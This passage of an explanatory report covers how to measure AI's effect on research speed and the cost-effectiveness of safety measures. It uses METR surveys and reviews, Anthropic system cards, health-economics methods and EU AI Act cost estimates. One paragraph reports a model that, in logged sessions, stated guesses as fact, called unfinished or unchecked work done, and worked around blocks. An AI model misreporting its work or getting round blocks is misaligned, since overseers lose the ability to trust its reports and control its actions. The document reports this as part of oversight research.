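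The median answer was 3 times for speed but 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The gap arises partly because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours a week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and four hours building a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without AI instead of 40, so she is 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is barely useful, and she would never have built it by hand, she has produced little extra value. METR guesses that Anthropic's employees may have reported speed rather than value, which would make their estimates too high.

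METR asked about value in three ways. It asked how many months respondents would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. Someone who answers two months to the first question should answer about half to the second. Answers to the three questions correlated only moderately, and answers to the first two differed more than METR had expected. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents because their answers had too many problems, such as claims that AI had both slowed them down and made them more productive.

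The survey also asked about other dates. The median respondent estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure can be roughly checked against METR's trial from about that time, in which developers took 19% longer with AI. If AI had slowed the survey's respondents by the same amount, 1.3 would be too high by a factor of about 1.5. But the respondents were different people doing different work, and AI probably helped many of them more than it helped the trial's developers, who already knew their code extremely well.

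Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at work that two of them had made public, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it believed AI agents could do.

The results may depend heavily on who chose to respond. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, although the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with strong views on AI may have been the most willing to finish a long survey. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each, but several still complained of fatigue.

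METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a common mistake. Or they may have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't confirm it.

Redwood recommends that AI companies carefully define what they are measuring and ask about the value of work. It also suggests surveying managers or people who study productivity, who see the results of many employees' work and may be less inclined to mistake being busy for being useful. Redwood would prefer that a third party run the surveys, and would rather survey employees who have thought hard about the definitions than an unbiased sample.

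### After the surveys

Anthropic's later system cards relied less on surveys when they assessed automated research.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Main evidence about replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Survey of 16 staff |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Daily use, supported by a survey of 18 staff |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | Daily use, with failures from 886 logged sessions |
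| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | Daily use, with a test based on past engineering problems |

Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5 (2026) reports that the model stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of the 886 sessions. In 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Anthropic used Claude to find these cases. The counts have a clear advantage over a survey because they come from records rather than memory, but someone still has to judge how many such failures would be acceptable in a replacement for a researcher.

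CoBench, the test that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, has a similar weak point, because its scores are measured but its threshold is a judgement by staff. The test gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states that a model able to replace the company's research staff should score at least 85%. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased model scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview 54.8% in the company's August risk report.

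In that August report, Anthropic still believed that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. The public version of the report omits many of the indicators Anthropic relied on.

### Letting outsiders look

Reviewers can avoid some of the problems of surveys if they can see a company's internal evidence. METR's review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's risk report, published in October 2026, is an example. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had judged the risk of catastrophic harm from it to be low as of July. METR's best guess was the same, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the method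 but affirmed that the risk is low.

After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR came to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside experts given the public report as their evidence dossier would probably all have overestimated how much the monitoring reduced the risk.

METR published the results of a larger investigation in November, based on employee interviews and internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, and its best guess was that AI's help with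 research had caused much of the acceleration. Thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic's threshold has probably been crossed.

This shows how much depended on data that outsiders lacked. Thezvi points out that the acceleration is hard to see in Anthropic's public models alone and becomes clear only when the unreleased ones are included. METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration before it saw the data. Anthropic was not necessarily wrong in April, because its models improved over the following months.

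The result also allows a rough check of employees' estimates of their own productivity. Redwood's formula converts the 12-fold productivity gain that some Anthropic staff had estimated by November into a 2.9-fold speedup in progress with Redwood's central exponent, or a 1.6-fold speedup with the exponent implied by Anthropic's argument in April. METR's estimate lies between these two figures, and its range includes both. So even with this much access, outside reviewers can't tell whether the employees overestimate their gains or the gains have little effect on progress. METR also warned that the acceleration may not extend to messier tasks.

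Outside reviewers who have access still need to ask people. METR assessed Mythos 5.1 using the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee who studies AI's effect on research. The employee described weaknesses in the model's judgement that METR then found in its own tests. This agreement is stronger evidence than a second employee's opinion would have been, because the tests could have contradicted the interview. METR also wrote in the assessment that it suspected the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview was too high.

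### What embedded evaluators may publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. These terms are better than those METR had for its review of the Opus 4.6 survey. Other evaluators at Anthropic have less access and more limited rights to publish.

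OpenAI made similar arrangements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed set of questions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Six people may be too few for an embedded review team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them. An embedded team can still choose what to sample, unlike a reviewer who sees only material the company has selected.

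Redactions can undo part of the benefit of outside review for everyone else. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. In the November study of Anthropic, by contrast, redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk, and prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers of that study have to trust METR's judgement much as readers of the April system card had to trust Anthropic's, although METR is independent and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. If an analyst uses such a result in a model, METR's published range is a better input than its central estimate, because outsiders cannot check the reasoning that narrowed the range to that estimate.

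Embedded evaluators could also help estimate the costs of safety work. With an employee's access, they might be able to check what a team remembers about a classifier against the company's records. The company would then have to agree to publish the totals, even though rivals would like to know how it divides its computing.

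## Turning the estimates into a cost-effectiveness result and reporting it

After estimating what a safety measure costs and how much harm it prevents, an analyst has to combine the two figures into a result that a funder, a company or a legislature can use. Health economists' standard methods for doing this mostly carry over to AI safety. The main complication is that the most common way of reporting the result becomes unreliable when the measure's effect may be close to zero.

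### Cost per incident and net benefit

The *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio* is the extra cost of one option over another (Δ*C*), divided by its extra effect (Δ*E*):

ratio = Δ*C* ÷ Δ*E*.

Here is an invented example. A company spends $540,000 on a misuse classifier, a figure that comes from six engineers' memories of the project, and uses it for one year. Without the classifier, there would be a 2% chance that year of a defined incident: an attack that relies on the company's model and causes at least $100 million in damage. A panel of experts estimates that the classifier reduces this chance by 40%. It therefore prevents 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008 incidents on average, and

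ratio = $540,000 ÷ 0.008 = $67.5 million per incident prevented.

The cost per incident is $540 million if the reduction is only 5%, and about $39 million if it is 70%. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out running costs, wrongly refused requests and any benefit after the first year.

The company also has to decide what preventing an incident is worth. If that value is *λ*, then

net benefit = *λ* × Δ*E* − Δ*C*.

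At $100 million per incident, the net benefit is $800,000 − $540,000 = $260,000, so the classifier is worth building. The ratio leads to the same decision, because $67.5 million is less than $100 million.

Chen, Bang and Hoch (2024), in *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, give both formulas and warn that the ratio has statistical problems. The worst of these appear when the effect might be zero. In the example, a 0.5% reduction in the chance of an incident gives a cost of $5.4 billion per incident prevented, and with no reduction the ratio is undefined. If the classifier instead raises the chance by 0.5%, perhaps because staff relax other safeguards, the ratio is −$5.4 billion. The three outcomes are almost equally disappointing, and their net benefits are close together, at −$530,000, −$540,000 and −$550,000.

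A negative ratio is also ambiguous. A classifier that costs $540,000 and causes 0.001 extra incidents has a ratio of −$540 million, and so does a change that saves $540,000 and prevents 0.001 incidents. Their net benefits, −$640,000 and $640,000, show which one to choose. You can also add net benefits across measures, but not ratios, as *Aligning opportunity cost and net benefit criteria* points out.

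The heart disease study *Cost-Effectiveness of a Home Based Intervention for Secondary Prevention of Readmission* sensibly reports net benefit instead of the cost-effectiveness ratio when the ratio is negative, or when the 95% interval for either the cost or the effect includes zero. Many AI safety measures would meet at least one of these conditions.

Calculating net benefit requires a value for *λ*, and AI safety has no agreed one. Health care has thresholds, but analysts disagree about them, so *A Markov computer simulation model of the economics of neuromuscular blockade*, which compares treatments for lung failure, tests every value from zero to $100,000 per year of healthy life. An AI safety analyst can likewise test a range of values per incident prevented.

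### From single numbers to a distribution

All three inputs in the example are uncertain. Suppose the engineers' memories put the cost between $348,000 and $732,000, and the experts put the chance of an incident between 0.5% and 5% and the reduction between 5% and 70%. Varying one input at a time gives:

| Input | Range | Cost per incident prevented | Net benefit at $100 million per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
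| Cost | $348,000 to $732,000 | $43.5 million to $91.5 million | $452,000 to $68,000 |
| Chance of an incident | 0.5% to 5% | $270 million to $27 million | −$340,000 to $1,460,000 |
| Reduction | 5% to 70% | $540 million to $39 million | −$440,000 to $860,000 |

The cost changes both the ratio and the net benefit the least. The reduction changes the ratio the most, by a factor of 14, but the chance of an incident changes the net benefit the most. The ratio becomes very large when the effect is very small, while very large effects account for most of the net benefit. An analyst choosing which estimate to improve should look at the net benefit, because the decision depends on it.

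The analyst can run a simulation to see the whole distribution, as SaferAI did for its ransomware scenario. Each input here has only three possible values, so we can do the calculation by hand. The table below gives the net benefit in each of nine scenarios, with the cost fixed at $540,000 and the probability of each value in brackets.

| Chance of an incident | Reduction of 5% (30%) | Reduction of 40% (35%) | Reduction of 70% (35%) |
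|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (40%) | −$515,000 | −$340,000 | −$190,000 |
| 2% (40%) | −$440,000 | $260,000 | $860,000 |
| 5% (20%) | −$290,000 | $1,460,000 | $2,960,000 |

The average is still $260,000, but the company has a 58% chance of losing money. The classifier is worth building anyway because the possible gains are much larger than the possible losses.

Dividing the average cost by the average effect gives $67.5 million per incident prevented. Averaging the ratios from each scenario instead gives $414 million, of which $259 million comes from the worst scenario. A funder needs the lower figure, because 1,000 such classifiers would cost $540 million and prevent eight incidents on average, or $67.5 million per incident. The average of the ratios gives as much weight to a classifier that prevents almost nothing as to one that prevents a lot.

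The nine scenarios assume that the chance of an incident and the reduction are independent, but experts' answers for the two are often related. Suppose one expert gives a 3% chance and a 20% reduction, because she thinks attackers are skilled and will evade the classifier, and another gives a 1% chance and a 60% reduction. Their averages are 2% and 40%, which multiply to 0.8%. But each expert's own answers multiply to 0.6%, so the cost per incident prevented is $90 million rather than $67.5 million. Drawing both values from the same expert, as SaferAI's simulation does, avoids this error.

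### What better information is worth

With a result this uncertain, the analyst has to decide whether to act on it, ask more experts or try to get records. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, explain how to put a price on learning more. The *expected value of perfect information* is

E[max net benefit] − max E[net benefit],

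where E means the average over all scenarios and max means the best available option. The first term assumes that the company learns the truth and then chooses. The second assumes that it has to choose now.

If the company has to choose now, it builds the classifier and gains $260,000 on average. If it knew the truth, it would build the classifier only in the four scenarios with a positive net benefit, and would gain

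0.14 × $260,000 + 0.14 × $860,000 + 0.07 × $1,460,000 + 0.07 × $2,960,000 = $466,200.

The difference is about $206,000. No amount of research on this decision is worth more than that.

The analyst can then calculate the value of learning one input while the others stay uncertain. Learning the exact cost is worth nothing, because the classifier would be worth building on average even at $732,000, so timesheets would not change the decision. Learning the reduction is worth $132,000, because there is a 30% chance that it is only 5%, in which case the company would avoid an average loss of $440,000 by not building the classifier. Learning the chance of an incident is worth $136,000.

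An outside analyst can use these values to decide whether to get records or consult experts again. Suppose the company's attack logs would reveal the reduction, and getting access to them would cost the analyst $50,000 in lawyers and staff time. The logs are worth up to $82,000 more than they cost. A second panel might cost only $10,000, about what SaferAI spent on its ransomware panel, but would be less reliable. Suppose it would call the classifier weak 70% of the time if the reduction is 5%, and 20% of the time otherwise. If the panel calls it weak, the average reduction falls to 25% and the company expects to lose $40,000 by building, which it can avoid by not building. The probability of that verdict is 35%, so the panel is worth 0.35 × $40,000 = $14,000, or $4,000 more than it costs. The analyst should try to get the logs, because the panel would be the better purchase only if the logs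 were much less informative than assumed here. However, the logs record blocked attacks, and someone would still have to judge how those relate to incidents.

A single record may give the values of several inputs. In an air pollution example, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues vary four numbers together, all describing how pollution affects strokes, because any new data on the subject would inform all four. A company's logs could likewise show both how many people attempt serious misuse and how many of them the classifier stops, so the analyst should estimate the value of learning both together.

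Information is worth most when the decision is close:

| Value of preventing one incident | Average net benefit | Chance that the classifier is worth its cost | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | −$140,000 | 28% | $139,000 |
| $100 million | $260,000 | 42% | $206,000 |
| $300 million | $1,860,000 | 76% | $85,000 |
| $1 billion | $7,460,000 | 88% | $35,000 |

The third column lists the values of what Chen and colleagues call a *cost-effectiveness acceptability curve*. Someone who values preventing an incident at $1 billion should build the classifier without spending much on studying it first. If five companies face the same decision and would all use the research, the value of the information is five times as high, which is a reason for a government or charity to pay for it.

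### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published models that compared ways of drawing people into AI safety research. It measured benefits in *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs) rather than incidents prevented. One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI systems withstand misleading inputs. The same work done later counts for less.

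For each participant, the model calculates

QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) d*t*,

where *s* is the value of the participant's role compared with a scientist's, *a* is ability, and the integral covers 60 years. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies this to three programmes. One was a prize for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. The others were a social event and a research workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

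| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Comparison: fund one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: fund one talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Dividing the effect by the cost, rather than the cost by the effect, avoids the problem with effects near zero. But a funder with money or staff for only one event can't choose between them from the last column alone. The social looks nine times as cost-effective as the workshop there, but the workshop produces 210 more QARYs for an extra $104,800. Those extra QARYs cost about $500 each, far less than the roughly $6,000 per QARY for funding a scientist. The modellers also note that a social is much harder to expand than a workshop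 or a prize.

Few of the inputs came from records:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prize money | $50,000 for the challenge, $100,000 for the workshop | Budgets |
| Attendance at the social and workshop | Several hundred at the social | Very rough estimates |
| Value of a professor, an engineer and a PhD student | 10, 0.1 and 0.1 scientists | Judgement |
| Relevance of trojan research | 10 times that of adversarial robustness | Judgement by the Center |
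| Research that shifts to trojans after the challenge | 2% for scientists, professors and PhD students | Beliefs of people who ran such programmes |
| Loss of value per year of delay | 20% | An argument about how fast new fields grow |

The time discount, together with smaller adjustments for productivity and for people who leave the field, reduces the results for all three programmes by a factor of about 14 but hardly changes how they compare with each other. The judgements about relevance are riskier. The modellers acknowledge that two plausible views of which research matters could change a programme's final result by a factor of more than 1,000.

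Readers mostly questioned the estimate for the social. One ran the published code and found that it credited the event with about half a QARY per attendee, which seemed high for a party. The same reader found that part of the calculation divided by 400 attendees, although the model's average was about 312. Another asked where the assumed changes in people's research came from. The modellers replied that they had asked practitioners which topics participants worked on before and after, then multiplied the answers by the Center's ratings of those topics. They called this method far from perfect and wanted to survey participants directly in future.

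The modellers also argued that these changes hardly affect the ranking, since the assumed effects per person differ by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differs by a factor of about 20. The reader answered that the ranking would change if one event actually converted 100 times as many people as another. The reader is right, because the factor of two was a judgement by the people the modellers had asked. The social would be only as cost-effective as the prize if its effect per attendee were 75 times smaller than assumed. Even an error that large is plausible, because someone who chats at a party for an hour may well not change their research at all.

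The comparison with direct funding confused people too. One year of a scientist's work counts as 84 QARYs on the assumptions that the scientist is ten times as able as average and would switch from an irrelevant topic to one worth ten times as much as adversarial robustness. Another reader looked for the tenfold ability in the code and found every ability setting equal to one. Publishing the code let strangers do this kind of checking for free.

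Another weakness of the Center's models for student programmes is that the modellers could not discuss their inputs with the organisers of one programme, the Atlas Fellowship, who were too busy. The modellers tried to compensate by leaning towards optimism about other organisations' programmes when they were very unsure. An analyst who does this should also report the result without the adjustment, so that readers can see how much it changes the estimate.

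Others have used the Center's unit without its method. In a later discussion of AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, someone assumed that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). That gives 333 QARYs per $1 million, close to the 340 the Center calculated for undergraduate stipends. But with a 20% yearly discount, a whole career of average research on adversarial robustness is worth at most five QARYs. Only unusually able people or unusually relevant work could reach ten, so the two figures are not comparable until someone checks which of these the estimate is based on.

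### Scores instead of money

More recent work ranks safety measures by score. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), 14 workshop participants rated how important various projects were for protecting AI systems, and seven other experts rated how difficult they would be. The cost-effectiveness score combines a project's importance, the effort it requires and how much others are already doing. "Cost" here covers coordination and organisational complexity as well as money.

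The project ranked most important, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, is not among the ten most cost-effective. A shared library of security tools and guidance ranks first for cost-effectiveness. Only two projects are in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: sharing information about incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. These rankings can help a funder decide what to look at first, but not how much to spend, because the scores don't represent dollars or incidents.

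Specifications for red-teaming rank second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses this, and also that two of the three own shares in the company. RAND, which employed several other authors, sent the disclosure to the reviewers and asked whether the scoring could favour anyone with a conflict. Readers still can't tell how the ranking would look if Irregular hadn't helped design the workshop, but they know to examine the red-teaming result most closely.

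### What legal rules would cost

Governments also rely on estimates of this kind when they write rules for AI. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated what companies would spend to comply with the proposed AI Act. It based its estimates on the time each new task would take, much as time-driven costing does. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, lists focus groups and expert interviews alongside the cost assessments.

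The study's best-known estimate is that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system for a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the Commission's figures to calculate that the law would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this calculation probably applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The main requirements cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission put at 5% to 15%. Many companies also do some of the required work anyway, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

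Multiplying €31 billion by 10% gives €3.1 billion, and the Commission's range gives about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. These figures rest on the assumption that high-risk systems cost as much as others on average, and they still include work companies would have done without the law. The tenfold difference between the headline figures therefore came mainly from the choice of which systems to count, rather than from estimates of how long the tasks would take.

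The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the written procedures a company follows to keep its products up to standard. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Ben Mueller said his €31 billion estimate took this cost into account. Commission staff replied that including it would be misleading, because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. Each position is reasonable for some firms. A manufacturer of medical devices would pay little extra, while a start-up with five employees might pay the full amount, so an average across all firms would describe neither well.

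Percentages can mislead even when they are correct. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) puts the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. This is far below 17%, but these are very large models. A fixed expense of €1 million is 17% of a €5.9 million project and 1% of a €100 million one. The Future Society also used its estimate to argue for stricter rules, while the Center for Data Innovation used its own to warn about the law's cost. A legislature comparing the two estimates should ask for the cost in euros per company. It would also need an estimate of the harm the rules prevent, which none of these figures includes.

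### What to disclose

A reader who sees only "$67.5 million per incident prevented" can't tell whether the 40% behind it came from eight independent specialists or from the team that built the classifier. Health economists have written standards to prevent this. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, cover economic evaluations in general, and Bojke and colleagues cover expert judgement within them. For AI safety estimates, these are the most important items:

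| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Questions | Exact wording, definitions, and the evidence the experts received |
| Panel | How the analyst found the experts, and how many declined or dropped out |
| Interests | Employers, shares, paid work, and public support for or opposition to the measure |
| Individual answers | Every expert's quantiles and reasons, before and after discussion, under codenames |
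| Aggregation | The rule and weights, when the analyst chose them, and the result under equal weights |
| Failed tests | Poor scores on known answers, contradictions, and questions the analyst dropped |
| Redactions | What is missing, who removed it, and whether it would raise or lower the result |

Reports often omit even basic details. In the tables that Soares and colleagues compiled for 20 health studies, 12 studies have no information on how the researchers recruited their experts, and nine have none on whether the experts answered in person, by telephone or by email. Bojke and colleagues suggest putting such details in a separate document if the report has too little room for them.

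Bojke and colleagues also want analysts to justify each choice of method and to test whether departing from the standard method changes the result. An analyst may adjust the answers to make them consistent, for example so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one, but not to make the experts appear to agree. Specialists who took no part in the elicitation should review the answers. For the invented classifier, someone from a rival company might notice that a 70% reduction is implausible, though the analyst would have to disclose that reviewer's interests too.

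The report should also label each input as a record, a recollection or a judgement, and include the simulation code. A reader who disagrees with the 2% chance of an incident can then replace it and see how the result changes.

Companies sometimes refuse to let an analyst publish an input, such as the share of attacks that get past a classifier. The analyst can instead publish the value at which the decision would change. In the example, where the chance of an incident is 2% and preventing one is worth $100 million, the classifier is worth building if it reduces that chance by more than 27%. An outside evaluator with access to the company's data could confirm that the evidence supports a reduction above 27% without revealing the estimate.
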